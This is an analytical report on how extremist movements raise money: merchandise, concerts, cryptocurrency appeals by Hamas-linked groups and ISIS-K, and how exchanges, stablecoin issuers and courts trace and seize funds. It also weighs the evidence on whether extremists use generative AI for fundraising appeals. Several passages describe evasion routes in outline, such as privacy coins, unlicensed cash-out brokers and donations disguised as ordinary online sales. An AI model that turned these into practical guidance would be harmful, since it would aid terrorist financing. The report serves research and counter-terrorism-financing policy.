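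FATF found in 2021 that far-right groups sell clothing, books and other goods with their logos or neo-Nazi symbols. They sell these goods online, at concerts and in shops that members own. Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi terrorist group founded in the United States, sold T-shirts and mugs online. In 2018 it sold T-shirt designs to support a member accused of killing a teenager in California. The group's founder said he had sold books through an online sales service to support it. FATF does not report how much these sales raised.

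Merchandise and events can also strengthen a movement in ways that a donation page does not. A T-shirt with a group's logo lets supporters recognise each other, and FATF found that concerts help far-right groups recruit members, spread their ideology and make contacts abroad. Blood and Honour, an international neo-Nazi network, began holding annual concerts near Porto, Portugal, in 2014, and more than 200 people from many European countries attended the one in November 2019. Contacts made at such events can also help a group get around restrictions at home, for example by holding a concert in a country that has not banned it.

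Large concerts can bring in a lot of money, and German authorities consider them one of the main sources of funding for the far right. Up to 6,000 people attended a concert in the town of Themar in 2017. At around €30 a ticket, it could have taken up to €180,000 before costs, though the German authorities described the event as exceptional. Far-right concerts in Belgium attracted between several dozen and several hundred people, according to FATF. At Themar's prices, an audience of 300 would bring in €9,000.

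Combat sports raise money in much the same way. The Counter Extremism Project's *Financing of Transnational Violent Right-Wing Extremist and Terrorist Structures* (2021) lists mixed-martial-arts tournaments, music events and festivals among the commercial activities of violent far-right networks. It concludes that these networks have become more professional and make "significant profits" from their various sources of income. Organisers can sell tickets and merchandise at the same event. FATF also lists fight clubs and joint training among far-right groups' fundraising events.

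A movement that owns a venue can earn rent or sell food and drink, but it may not make a profit. In 2011 an activist from Die Heimat, then called the NPD, bought a restaurant in the German state of Hesse that became a popular venue for far-right concerts and meetings. According to FATF, a court was due to auction the building in early 2018 to pay off the party's debts, but a loan from a member prevented the sale. Later that year, police investigating the activist for robbery and weapons offences found guns, ammunition and a makeshift shooting range there.

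Membership fees are a steadier source of income than donations because members have to pay them, but they are limited by what members can afford. Groups collect them in cash or through accounts at local banks. FATF reported that two leading Czech far-right groups relied mainly on fees, and that one also sold propaganda at events and through an online shop, but their total income remained fairly small.

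A terrorist designation affects a group's sales as well as its donations. Canada designated Blood and Honour and its armed branch, Combat 18, in 2019. In 2021 it added the Proud Boys and two neo-Nazi groups, Atomwaffen Division and the Base. Selling these groups' merchandise or collecting their membership fees could then count as terrorist financing, according to FATF.

In 2026 FATF described fundraisers who disguise donations as online sales, marketplace listings or tickets, so that the money mixes with what looks like genuine trade. A moderator looking for extremist symbols would find none in a listing for an ordinary coat. FATF did not publish a case or a sum. Most of the merchandise cases described above date from between 2017 and 2019, so they may be a poor guide to current sales.

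Other goods have no connection with the seller's ideology. Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, had sold fake university diplomas online from 2006. His customers did not have to share his beliefs or know about them. The income paid for travel, weapons and bomb ingredients, and allowed him to prepare without an ordinary job. By April 2011 he had emptied his bank accounts and was relying on ten credit cards. According to FATF, he eventually could no longer postpone the attack because he lacked money.

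### Which method brings in the most money?

The published figures measure different things, so they cannot be ranked reliably. The ADL counted the money campaigns raised, Squire counted withdrawals, and the estimate for Themar covers ticket sales before costs. Some of the figures can be converted into monthly amounts, which vary widely. Yousuf's GoFundMe campaigns brought in about $400 a month and the French network about €25,000, while Fuentes received about $13,000 a month on DLive. The 32 lowest-earning streamers in Squire's sample averaged little more than $200 a month.

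A crowdfunding campaign can raise a large sum quickly, especially after a shocking event, but the organiser usually needs a new reason to ask again. Creator payments can continue for as long as the audience stays and the platform allows them. Membership fees and monthly donations are probably the most dependable, though the known examples are small. Shops can also provide regular income, but a group has to pay for stock before selling it. Concerts can lose money.

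Publicity helps fundraisers reach donors, but it also draws attention to them. FATF noted in 2023 that crowdfunding attracts more scrutiny than less public methods, and that terrorist groups under close watch may avoid it for that reason. A false charity can appeal to the general public while hiding its purpose. A streamer's politics are obvious to anyone who watches, but the companies that process the payments may know little about the programme. Merchandise such as T-shirts may carry an easily recognised logo that doesn't appear in the bank record.

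Of these methods, false charity appeals could plausibly benefit most from generative AI, because they have to persuade strangers. AI would be less useful to a streamer whose fans pay out of personal attachment, or to a concert promoter who needs thousands of people to travel to a small town. Even a convincing appeal has to reach people willing to give, and FATF found that some campaigns fail because their organisers cannot attract support from their own networks.

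## How do movements raise cryptocurrency, and how often is it traced or seized?

A cryptocurrency payment does not need a company's approval, whereas a crowdfunding site can close a campaign and a bank can refuse a transfer. A fundraiser can create an address, a string of letters and digits that works much like an account number, without using a bank or giving a name. Once the fundraiser publishes the address, anyone anywhere who owns the right currency can pay into it within minutes. This suits a designated group whose donors live in countries where banks would block the payment.

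A cryptocurrency payment leaves a record that neither the sender nor the recipient can erase. Computers around the world keep copies of the blockchain, which lists the amount, the time and the two addresses for each transfer. Suppose a supporter in Canada buys $25 of a stablecoin from an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and sends it to the address in an appeal. The exchange has checked the supporter's passport. If the police learn two years later that the address belonged to a terrorist group, they can find the $25 on the blockchain, see that it came from the exchange and ask the exchange who sent it. Cash given to a courier would probably have left no record.

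*Crypto Crime in Context* (Levin, 2023), a Chainalysis co-founder's testimony to a US congressional committee, contrasted public blockchains with banking. Governments usually learn about bank payments from the banks' own reports, which rarely arrive in real time, and they have to ask other countries about accounts abroad. On a public blockchain, every government can see every payment, though not the names behind it. Some currencies, such as Monero, hide their transactions.

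### Hamas, from public appeals to captured websites

In early 2019 the al-Qassam Brigades, the military wing of Hamas, asked for bitcoin on social media and then on its own websites. The group boasted that donations were untraceable and posted videos on how to give anonymously, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Global Disruption of Three Terror Finance Cyber-Enabled Campaigns*. Donations were modest at first. DW reported that the address in one 2019 post received about $30,000 that year.

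The donations turned out to be traceable. In August 2020 the US government announced that its agents had tracked and seized all 150 accounts that laundered money to and from the Brigades' own accounts. The agents had also obtained search warrants relating to donors in the United States and taken over one of the group's websites, which they ran in secret, so people who thought they were funding Hamas sent bitcoin to the US government. The same operation targeted al-Qaida and its allies in Syria, some of which posed as charities, and an alleged Islamic State facilitator who sold face masks online with false safety claims. In total, the agents seized more than 300 accounts. The accounts held about $2 million, according to the Reuters report *Hamas armed wing announces suspension of bitcoin fundraising* (al-Mughrabi, 2023).

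Hamas kept asking for bitcoin for more than two years, most recently on 10 April 2023, according to MEMRI, which monitors Middle Eastern media. Later that month the Brigades announced they would stop accepting it, citing "concern about the safety of donors". Levin presented this as an admission that cryptocurrency is too transparent for terrorists, though Chainalysis did not take the statement at face value and kept looking for donations. A Gaza economist, Mohammad Abu Jayyab, told Reuters that Hamas might have returned to older methods or found more advanced ones. The announcement is good evidence that tracing had frightened donors, but it is weak evidence about Hamas's total income, since the group asked supporters to keep giving "by all available means".

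The best-known cryptocurrency appeal after the attack of 7 October 2023 came from Gaza Now. In March 2024, TRM Labs' *US and UK Sanctions Authorities Target Gaza Now for Supporting Hamas* reported that Gaza Now had raised roughly $32,000 since the attack, up from Elliptic's October figure of $21,000. TRM also reported that addresses linked to Gaza Now had received over $4.3 million since August 2021, so more than 99% of that money arrived before the attack. The $4.3 million includes everything the addresses received, whether or not it came from donors.

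Gaza Now suspended its public appeal two days after the attack and told supporters to contact it privately. It later resumed the appeal but refused USDT, the largest dollar stablecoin, presumably because its issuer, Tether, had frozen some of the group's addresses. In March 2024 the United States and Britain sanctioned Gaza Now, its founder, and a business partner who had given the group thousands of dollars through two companies, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Hamas-Aligned Terrorist Fundraising Network* (2024).

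US prosecutors allege that Gaza Now also handled much larger sums that donors had given in ordinary money. In June 2026 they charged a San Diego man who they say raised about $600,000 in three months through online campaigns for humanitarian aid. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Diego Resident Charged with Conspiring to Provide Material Support to Hamas*, he sent about $116,000 to a Hamas member and tried to convert another $382,000 into cryptocurrency to send through Gaza Now. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, he tried to move about 12 times as much as TRM found Gaza Now had received in cryptocurrency since the attack, and his donors may never have handled any cryptocurrency.

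By October 2024, supporters were again sending cryptocurrency to addresses that Hamas allegedly controlled. They got the addresses, a changing set of at least 17, from a group chat that claimed ties to Hamas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Hamas Terrorist Financing Scheme Through Seizure of Cryptocurrency* (March 2025) describes how the money went into one main wallet and then through exchanges and brokers. The network had laundered more than $1.5 million in under six months, and the FBI seized about $201,400 of it.

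The investigation started on 6 February 2025, when an informant told the FBI about a Telegram post that asked supporters to email for payment details, according to Source NM's *FBI Albuquerque, federal prosecutors seize cryptocurrency allegedly meant for Hamas*. The informant wrote to the address four days later and received instructions within hours. On 17 February a second informant passed on seven more places to send money. Generative AI might help an appeal like this reach more strangers, some of whom could be informants.

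The FBI obtained two more seizure warrants, in June and October 2025, and announced the results in September 2026. It had seized more than $560,000 and gained control of websites and communication platforms that Hamas used for fundraising and recruitment, according to the Associated Press' *FBI seizes over $560,000 in crypto meant to fund Hamas* (2026). The total appears to include the $201,400 from March 2025, so the two later warrants brought in roughly $360,000. As in 2020, agents used the sites to intercept new donations, according to Fox Business' *DOJ seizes $560K in cryptocurrency allegedly intended for Hamas*.

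The FBI also obtained information about thousands of people who had contacted Hamas about giving money, some of whom wanted to use more traditional payment methods, according to Crowdfund Insider's *FBI Seizes $560,000 in Crypto and Donor Records Tied to Hamas*. These records could be more useful to investigators than the $560,000, which fits Levitt and Bauer's argument that financial controls are valuable because they reveal networks. But an email to Hamas does not prove that the sender paid anything. The 2020 seizure had only a temporary effect, since the Brigades were still running a fundraising site six years later and officials estimated that the wider network had received millions of dollars.

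### ISIS-Khorasan and the far right

ISIS-K prints appeals for cryptocurrency in its magazine, including at least one for Monero. Rousselle (2026), in *Propaganda as Financial Infrastructure*, argues that printing an appeal in official propaganda both advertises it and gives donors a reason to believe that the address belongs to the group. Donors need that assurance because they have no bank or consumer law to rely on.

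ISIS-K's finance office receives money from other regional branches of Islamic State as well as from donors, according to GNET. The $2 million linked to the 134 addresses that the US Treasury sanctioned in July 2026 may therefore include transfers within the organisation, so it is not a reliable measure of donor support.

*National Security Advisory*, a 2026 list of cryptocurrency risks compiled by Senator Warren's committee staff, cites a TRM finding that ISIS-K mostly uses stablecoins to move and store money. It also quotes FATF as observing that terrorist groups which use cryptocurrency often choose stablecoins and experiment with currencies that hide who is paying. Nobody can freeze Monero, one of these currencies, the way an issuer can freeze a stablecoin, but arrests can still cut off a group's access to it, as they did for ISIS-K. For such currencies, arrests may matter more than tracing.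 Rousselle mentions that French police arrested a man in November 2025 in connection with financing ISIS-K and spreading its propaganda.

Far-right fundraisers often have less reason to hide their donations. In January 2021, Chainalysis reported that a donor in France had sent 28.15 bitcoins, then worth about $522,000, to 22 addresses the month before, many of them belonging to far-right activists. Nick Fuentes received about $250,000 of it, more than twice what he withdrew from DLive in ten months. Chainalysis could trace the payment easily, but that gave the authorities no grounds to seize it. Fuentes was not a designated terrorist, and bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze the money.

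Canada's financial intelligence unit, Fintrac, found that ideologically motivated extremists had adapted after the country listed several far-right groups as terrorist entities, and were turning more to crowdfunding, money-transfer businesses and cryptocurrency. McKay reported this for the Investigative Journalism Foundation, which obtained Fintrac's report. Fintrac also saw women in central roles in international financing networks.

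### An addition to cash, banks and hawala

The Hamas cases involve online donation pages, exchanges and brokers as well as blockchains. Davis calls such combinations "hybrid threat finance networks" in her July 2026 study for RUSI. The study found that digital assets supplement older methods, including hawala. Terrorists use digital assets particularly to send money between supporters, intermediaries and organisations. Her three case studies all concern Islamic State: a Canadian financing network, the group's own finances and the Crocus City Hall attack. According to *New Research* (2026), a post from her company, Insight Threat Intelligence, she chose them partly because NATO sponsored the project, but argues that the same pattern appears across other movements.

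Insight Threat Intelligence's *Trends in Terrorist Financing 2020-2025* draws on 1,150 records that Davis's staff gather from news reports, indictments and government publications. They note the group, the country and how the group raised, moved, stored or hid the money, and add about 190 cases a year. The collection goes back to 2018, but Davis uses only cases from 2020 onwards because the earlier ones are less reliable.

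Earlier research found very little use of cryptocurrency by terrorists. Jofre, Aziani and Villa examined how terrorists moved money in 121 cases from 2010 to 2020. Banks featured in 54% of the cases, hawala in 24% and cryptocurrency in 4%, or about five cases, according to Davis's review for Insight Threat Intelligence, *Digital Dark Money*. Her own book, based on data up to 2020, had put cryptocurrency at 6%. In the review, she wrote that its use had increased significantly since 2021.

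Some of that increase may come from better detection. Davis acknowledges that her sources lag behind events and probably undercount hawala. A hawala broker's dealings may never reach a court or a newspaper, while cryptocurrency payments stay on a public ledger and prosecutors tend to announce seizures. Cryptocurrency's share of reported cases is therefore likely to be larger than its share of terrorist financing. This bias affects her finding that groups combine methods less, because a single well-documented case can show it.

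### Working out who owns an address

Analysts begin tracing by grouping addresses that probably have the same owner. A single bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the payer needs a secret key for each, so analysts infer that one person or company controls them all. Stablecoin payments usually come from a single address, so analysts rely more on patterns, such as many donation addresses forwarding money to one wallet. They then need to identify the owner, whose name may come from a published appeal, a captured phone, an informant or exchange records.

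This work helped make it possible to seize the 150 Hamas-linked accounts in 2020, and the Justice Department credited Chainalysis with assisting. But identification often comes late, as TRM Labs acknowledges, and by then the money may be gone.

Tracing also becomes much harder when money enters a business that pools its customers' deposits, as exchanges normally do. The coins that leave an exchange for one customer may have come from another. Only the exchange knows whose deposit matches which withdrawal, Chainalysis explained in a post quoted by Fortune.

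BuyCash, a money-transfer business in Gaza, shows how long an investigation can take. US investigators identified transfers through it in support of Hamas in 2019, and Israel seized an account involving it in 2021. The United States sanctioned it only after the October 2023 attack. In July 2025 US prosecutors made public a lawsuit to keep about $2 million linked to the business, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Unseals Civil Action Filed Against Approximately $2M in Digital Currency*. One account had reportedly received at least $4 million to support Hamas.

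### Screening by exchanges

Most people who receive cryptocurrency eventually want ordinary money, and a licensed exchange is a convenient place to get it. The exchange verifies its customers' identities and uses software to check the addresses they deal with against lists of suspicious ones. When it finds a match, it can block the payment, freeze the account and file a suspicious activity report. Governments help by publishing addresses. TRM Labs counted 21 cryptocurrency-related sanctions decisions in the European Union, Britain and the United States in 2025, and 16 of them included addresses. TRM also runs a network that police can use to alert exchanges immediately to a suspicious address.

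Screening works only if the exchange takes it seriously. In 2023 Binance, the world's largest exchange, agreed to pay over $4 billion to settle with US authorities. According to The Jerusalem Post, its failings included not preventing or reporting transactions with Hamas's military wing, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, al-Qaida and Islamic State. Binance was more cooperative by the March 2025 case, when it froze related accounts on its own initiative and gave the FBI records on two account holders whom the agent suspected of financing the network. The FBI seized about $111,500 from three accounts registered to Palestinians in Turkey and elsewhere.

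Stricter screening by exchanges may push customers to other services. TRM estimates that flows between sanctioned parties and centralised exchanges, which hold customers' money, fell by nearly 30% between 2024 and 2025, while sanctioned parties' flows through decentralised services and high-risk services without identity checks rose by over 200%. TRM attributes the change partly to better screening. A small fundraiser could also switch services, but most of the money in these estimates had links to Russia, so the pattern may not hold for terrorists. The two percentages also can't be used to work out how much of the business lost by centralised exchanges moved to the other services.

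### Freezing by stablecoin issuers

A stablecoin issuer can freeze coins even in a private wallet that no exchange controls. The issuer needs to know the wallet's address and have a reason to act, usually a police request or a sanctions list. In the March 2025 case, Tether froze about $90,000 at the FBI's request until agents could serve a warrant. Tether also helped transfer the BuyCash money to the US government.

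Even a cooperative issuer can freeze only the money still in a wallet. Tether froze the funds 34 days after the first informant's tip. Warren's staff cite an FBI finding that one main wallet, apparently the one in this case, received about $75,000 in USDT a week. At that rate, about $365,000 would have passed through it during those 34 days, four times what Tether froze. A fundraiser can also ask for a different currency, as Gaza Now did when it stopped accepting USDT. The change probably inconvenienced its donors, but nobody has published an estimate of how many stopped donating.

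### Seizure by the courts

A freeze stops money from moving, but a government needs a court's permission to keep it. In the United States, prosecutors can use civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself, without first convicting anyone. They must still prove that the money is forfeitable, and their complaints are only allegations until then. In practice, they also need someone who can hand it over, such as an exchange, an issuer or a person who knows the secret key. If a group keeps bitcoin in a private wallet and nobody gives up the key, agents can track the bitcoin but can't seize it.

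Nobody knows how much cryptocurrency terrorists hold, so no reliable figure exists for how often the authorities seize it. Governments announce seizures but rarely mention the payments they missed. In the March 2025 case, the FBI seized $201,400 from a network that had laundered more than $1.5 million, or at most 13% of the total. The BuyCash lawsuit involved about $2 million, equal to half of what one account had reportedly received, but the money may have come from other accounts. Israel's first seizure of cryptocurrency from Hezbollah and Iran's Quds Force, in 2023, was worth $1.7 million, according to Chainalysis, which helped with the seizure.

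Seizures do not always lead to arrests. When prosecutors published the March 2025 warrant, Source NM could not find out whether anyone faced charges over the network. Two unnamed people with experience of federal criminal cases told the outlet that it was unusual to publish such a document before charging anyone. The 2020 operation did lead to charges against two Turkish men accused of laundering money through an unlicensed transfer business.

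Brokers like these are a weak point in all four controls. A broker can accept cryptocurrency from a group's wallet and pay out cash in another city, and an unlicensed one may do so without checking customers or filing a suspicious activity report. The blockchain shows the coins reaching the broker but not who collected the cash. *Assessing Terrorist Use of Virtual Asset Intermediaries*, a RUSI briefing (Owen, 2025), examines the services that convert cryptocurrency into cash for Hamas, Hezbollah and Islamic State, drawing partly on another tracing company's internal investigations. Rousselle wants platforms to pass the addresses that circulate in propaganda to financial intelligence units, so that investigators can start following the money before it reaches a broker.

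## Have extremists used generative AI to raise money so far?

There is very little public evidence that extremists use generative AI to ask for money, although they do use the technology and many of them ask for donations. The strongest evidence would be a fundraising appeal made with AI, ideally with a record of how much it raised. AI propaganda in a channel where extremists also ask for donations is weaker evidence, because donors might have given just as much without it. Most of what researchers have published about AI and terrorist financing consists of forecasts, which are weaker still because they don't describe anything that has happened yet.

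### Appeals made with AI

No published court case appears to involve a terrorist fundraiser using AI to make an appeal. Recent prosecutions involve older methods. The San Diego man charged in June 2026 had allegedly been asking for donations since about 2022 through social media, crowdfunding sites and a supposed charity, according to the US Department of Justice. He also posted an hour-long propaganda video about the attack of 7 October 2023. He could have done all of this without AI. A Council of Europe report lists mobile payments, online wallets, crowdfunding, transfers between individuals and appeals on social media among the technologies that terrorists in Europe use for funding, but it does not list AI.

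AI companies' own reports also provide little evidence. They have concentrated on cybercriminals, according to *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026), which is based partly on monitoring by Moonshot, a company that tracks extremists online. The documented cases Blazakis cites involve North Korean hackers who used AI-generated content in phishing emails and Iranian hackers who used ChatGPT to deceive their targets. Both countries sponsor terrorism, but neither case involved an appeal for donations.

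The closest known link between AI content and fundraising appeals dates from early 2024. For *AI Caliphate*, Criezis (2024) collected 286 images that Islamic State supporters had made or enhanced with AI and posted on Instagram, Pinterest and other sites. Of these, 28 came from an account that reported news from the camps in eastern Syria and promoted fundraisers allegedly organised by people living there. The French network that raised €250,000 was collecting for women in such camps, so the cause does attract money. But the account posted AI images only occasionally, and those images were made by others and did not explicitly support Islamic State. Criezis does not report that any of the images included an appeal for money or that the fundraisers raised any.

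AI images of suffering have also circulated without a known appeal for money. *Making nightmares into reality*, an Associated Press article (Klepper, 2025), reports that extremist groups spread fake pictures of bloodied, abandoned babies in bombed buildings during the war between Israel and Hamas. A false charity would want this kind of picture. Klepper reports that violent groups in the Middle East and antisemitic groups in the United States used them to recruit members, but doesn't mention donations.

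### ISIS-Khorasan's news bulletins and magazine

ISIS-K is the most important case of AI propaganda appearing alongside appeals for money. *Caliphate AI*, by Thakkar and Speckhard, describes how an Islamic State supporter circulated AI-generated video news bulletins about the group's operations after the Crocus City Hall attack in March 2024. In May, similar videos claimed attacks in Afghanistan. One, released after an attack in Bamiyan, showed a synthetic newsreader, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Subrahmanian, 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

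Supporters probably made the bulletins, although some accounts credit ISIS-K itself. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, attribute both the March and May videos to supporters. RNZ (2024) reported that Federico Borgonovo, a RUSI researcher, had traced one AI-generated video to a supporter who combined statements and data from Islamic State's official news outlet. Donors have less reason to trust a payment address in a supporter's video than one in official propaganda, however professional the video looks.

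The bulletins may have put some donors off. Broekaert and Clarke write that they started an argument among supporters about whether Muslims could use tools that "disbelievers" had trained, and later videos blurred the newsreader's face, apparently because of a religious objection to imitating living beings. Criezis found a similar dispute over AI pictures, which some supporters called un-Islamic. The account that had posted about three-quarters of the images later produced mostly pictures of flags.

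ISIS-K's magazine, *Voice of Khorasan*, links AI and fundraising more closely. GNET has shown that it printed appeals for donations in Monero. In June 2025 it published an article that told readers to use AI and called this a personal religious duty. It later withdrew that description but left the rest of the article in circulation. Broekaert and Clarke ran a passage urging readers to learn about AI through a detection program, which classified it as entirely AI-generated. If the program was right, ISIS-K has published AI-written text in a magazine that also asks for donations.

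Still, the magazine's advice had little to do with fundraising. It recommended AI for translation and media campaigns without going into detail, and Broekaert and Clarke found it shallow. The only moneymaking use they mention is thinking up businesses that Islamic law permits, such as selling modest clothing.

Nobody has shown that any of this affected ISIS-K's income. Alexe (2026), in *Agentic Smurfing*, an article for GNET, gives an estimate of between $25,000 and $100,000 a month in cryptocurrency. That range is so wide that donations could have doubled or halved after the bulletins and stayed within it.

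### Jihadist videos on TikTok

A larger wave of AI content has come from young people with little or no connection to an organisation. *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) describes a six-month study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. The study found 150 TikTok videos from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views in total. The creators used popular AI templates to put terrorists into football crowds, dance routines and cartoons. The most popular videos featured Zahran Hashim, who led the Easter bombings that killed 269 people in Sri Lanka in 2019.

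ISD divides the creators into supporters of jihadist groups, fans of mass killers who mock Christian victims, and trolls who want attention. All three groups enjoyed the violence. ISD does not report that any of them asked for donations or earned creator payments. Many had no organisation to collect for, and a troll who puts a bomber in a dance video may not want to fund the bomber's movement.

The AI videos glorifying terrorists did find an audience, averaging about 36,000 views each. One account got more than 137,000 views for 25 cartoon versions of official Islamic State propaganda. After ISD's research accounts had watched five such videos, TikTok began recommending more. A fundraiser who could reach that many people might find a few donors, but would have to keep the account open long enough to direct them somewhere. All 71 accounts had disappeared by 8 September 2026, the day ISD published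 its findings, although 42 were still active six days earlier.

### Far-right content and AI tools for sale

The far right uses AI images more widely than jihadists do, particularly to oppose immigration, according to *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025). Wells, a security consultant who used to head research at a UN counter-terrorism body, mentions examples from Italy, Germany, France and Ireland. Far-right broadcasters are also known to earn money from their audiences, as the DLive ledger showed. Some of them have probably earned creator payments from AI images or videos, but no published study separates that money from their other income.

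Some of the people who profit from such content don't belong to a movement. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2026), produced with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, identified a commercial network in Sri Lanka that made money from anti-migrant messages aimed at the United Kingdom. Whatever tools the network used, it was a business, so the proceeds would have gone to its operators. It may have helped the far right by spreading its ideas without giving it any money.

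Neves describes another possible source of income, the sale of AI tools to extremists. Moonshot's researchers found people advertising AI-assisted tools for harassment and other crimes on Telegram channels linked to the Com, a loose network of cybercriminals and groups that extort and abuse children. One tool for exposing people's private details had a professional-looking website with several price levels. An earlier version of the site listed the administrator of an extortion channel as a contact. Neves doesn't say how many customers these sellers had. Many members of the Com have no political or religious cause, so the network is at best a borderline extremist movement.

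Neves also found sovereign citizens, who deny that the government has authority over them, sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Forecasts and a claim about automated laundering

Many writers say that AI will help terrorists raise money, and some write as if it already does. Hemrajani (2024) opens *The Use of AI in Terrorism*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, by saying that extremists have reportedly used AI to boost propaganda, recruitment and financing. There is plenty of evidence that they have used it for propaganda, but eighteen months later Blazakis still found little research on AI and terrorist financing.

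The literature that Blazakis reviewed relies heavily on projections. A UN report on algorithms and terrorism forecast growth in AI-enabled fundraising but did not describe it as the most immediate threat. A NATO-accredited centre argued that AI could make violent groups' finances more secure and sophisticated, but acknowledged that some of its assessments were based on the technology's potential rather than confirmed use. Blazakis himself forecasts that Iran could use AI to get money to Hezbollah and the Houthis without detection. These projections are plausible, but they are not independent observations, and even together they do not establish that a single case has occurred.

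In a CSIS article, Subrahmanian expects AI to strengthen terrorist financing mainly through fraud and deception, including fake charities and invented humanitarian appeals, rather than through sophisticated financial innovation. Subrahmanian adds that some groups will benefit much more than others, because terrorists are usually less capable than criminals who care only about money and because financial surveillance is improving.

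Alexe goes further than any of these forecasts, claiming that ISIS-K and Hamas-linked networks have already begun using autonomous software to split up and launder cryptocurrency donations. The evidence consists of seizures and of payment patterns that people could have produced without AI, and Alexe cites no case in which investigators found a group in possession of the software. The article is also unreliable on an easily checked figure. It says that Gaza Now received nearly $4.5 million in cryptocurrency after the October 2023 attack, but almost all the money that TRM Labs traced had arrived before the attack.

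### Is adoption really slow?

Wells argued in September 2025 that extremists had taken up generative AI slowly and without much of a plan. He cited an analysis of X posts by British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025, which found AI-generated content in only about 2% of them. ISIS-K's newsreader had attracted wide coverage but had not become a standard way of making propaganda. Wells saw little evidence that extremist material had surged in volume or was reaching new kinds of people, or that AI had made it more persuasive.

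The 2% figure is useful because most writing on the subject collects examples of AI use and ignores everything else that extremists post. However, it covers only one country, one platform and five months, and it may miss chatbot-edited text, which is harder for an analyst to recognise than a strange-looking image. It also measures how often extremists used AI, which is a poor guide to income because a campaign needs only one good appeal.

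Wells then compared extremists with organised criminals, who had adopted AI faster and with clearer results, above all in fraud. He considered several explanations. Many AI tools are free and easy to use, so a lack of skills or money is probably not the reason. Moderators miss so much ordinary propaganda that they are unlikely to be removing most of the extremists' AI content. Some old, hierarchical criminal groups had adopted AI, so age and hierarchy alone do not seem to explain why extremists have been slower. Ideology may be part of the answer, since criminals have fewer scruples about which technology they use. Wells also suggested that extremists may have found that their existing methods work well enough.

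Criminals have used AI to persuade strangers to give them money, much as a false charity does. If extremists have been slow to copy them, it is probably not because the technology is unsuitable.

The most serious challenge to Wells comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of the two main factions of Boko Haram, one of which belongs to Islamic State. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions had specialist AI units, which managed accounts and paid subscriptions to several chatbots, answered commanders' questions and trained others. Foreign jihadists came to teach selected commanders, and one session had about 30 to 50 people. A former fighter said the trainers "used a projector to show how it works", according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

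The former members of the Islamic State faction said these training sessions took place between 2023 and 2025. Much of this activity was therefore already under way when Wells described adoption as slow, but researchers who studied propaganda online could not have seen it. The case also weakens the idea that hierarchy slows a group's adoption of AI, because Boko Haram's leaders decided who could use AI and passed its answers down to the fighters.

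Juelich's findings are about fighting, however. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) lists attack planning, weapons, explosives, logistics and security among the uses she documented, but not fundraising. The omission may reflect how Boko Haram gets its money more than whether AI is useful for fundraising, since Islamic State's affiliates live mainly by extortion and taxation, which don't require well-written appeals. Her study also relies on former members' memories and doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities.

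Evidence from Europe and North America fits Wells's view more easily. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI between the start of 2025 and October 2026. Wells had predicted that AI would turn up in more investigations simply because more people were using it, and had warned against treating every instance as innovation. A plotter who asks a chatbot a question may previously have used a search engine. The paper examined how plotters prepared for violence, so its count doesn't show whether any of them used AI to get money.

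Neves replies directly to Wells, arguing that "experimental" and "ad-hoc" no longer describe extremists' use of AI as well as they did. Neves cites jihadist Telegram channels devoted to teaching the use of AI and Islamic State supporters asking for advice on models sold to criminals, but still concludes that extremists remain "significantly behind" cybercriminals. Marcus Fowler, a former CIA agent quoted by Klepper in December 2025, had similarly said that militant groups still regarded the more sophisticated uses as "aspirational".

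Wells therefore seems to have been right about public propaganda in 2025 but too confident about what organised groups were doing in private. Slow adoption so far is also a poor predictor of later use. Broekaert and Clarke say terrorists commonly use a technology badly at first, refine their methods as commercial products improve, and only later make a breakthrough. Wells noted that terrorists were slow to adopt cryptocurrency partly because the public was, whereas hundreds of millions of people were already using AI.

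### Why the lack of cases is weak evidence

The public record might look much as it does now even if chatbots had drafted, say, one in five extremist appeals in 2026. A donor or moderator would see a competent paragraph in the right language, with nothing to show who or what wrote it. A prosecutor trying to prove intent would have little reason to tell a court how the organiser wrote the post. Cases also take years to reach court. Khalilullah Yousuf, for example, pleaded guilty in 2025 to offences that ended in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release.

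The evidence is also scattered among the companies that see the prompt, the post and the payment, and some may be held elsewhere. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, pointed out in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that intelligence agencies may have classified reports on terrorists' use of AI and that researchers may learn things from interviews.

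None of this is evidence that AI-assisted fundraising is common. A movement whose supporters already donate has little reason to change its appeals. Evidence would also be scarce if extremists had tried AI appeals and raised nothing, since groups rarely publicize failed campaigns.

Even a confirmed case might not show whether AI increased donations. If police found an AI-written appeal on the laptop of a fundraiser who had collected €5,000, they still wouldn't know whether an appeal in the fundraiser's own words would have raised just as much. Answering that would require comparing similar appeals written with and without AI, and court papers are unlikely to provide such a comparison.

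## Would AI-written appeals bring in more donations?

A more persuasive appeal does not always raise more money, because a campaign's income also depends on how many people see it and whether their payments arrive. A simple equation separates the factors:

money received = people reached × share who give × average gift × share that gets through

In a hypothetical campaign, an appeal reaches 200,000 people, and 0.05% of them (100 people) give an average of $40, for a total of $4,000. Platforms, banks or the authorities stop 40% of that, so the movement receives $2,400. If an AI-written appeal doubled the share of people who give, the movement would receive $4,800. But if the new appeal also attracted more attention from moderators and investigators, and the share of money that gets through fell from 60% to 30%, the movement would still receive $2,400.

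The factors also affect each other. Translating the appeal might double its audience to 400,000, but the new readers would probably care less about the cause. If the share who give fell to 0.03%, the campaign would have 120 donors and receive $2,880, only a fifth more than before.

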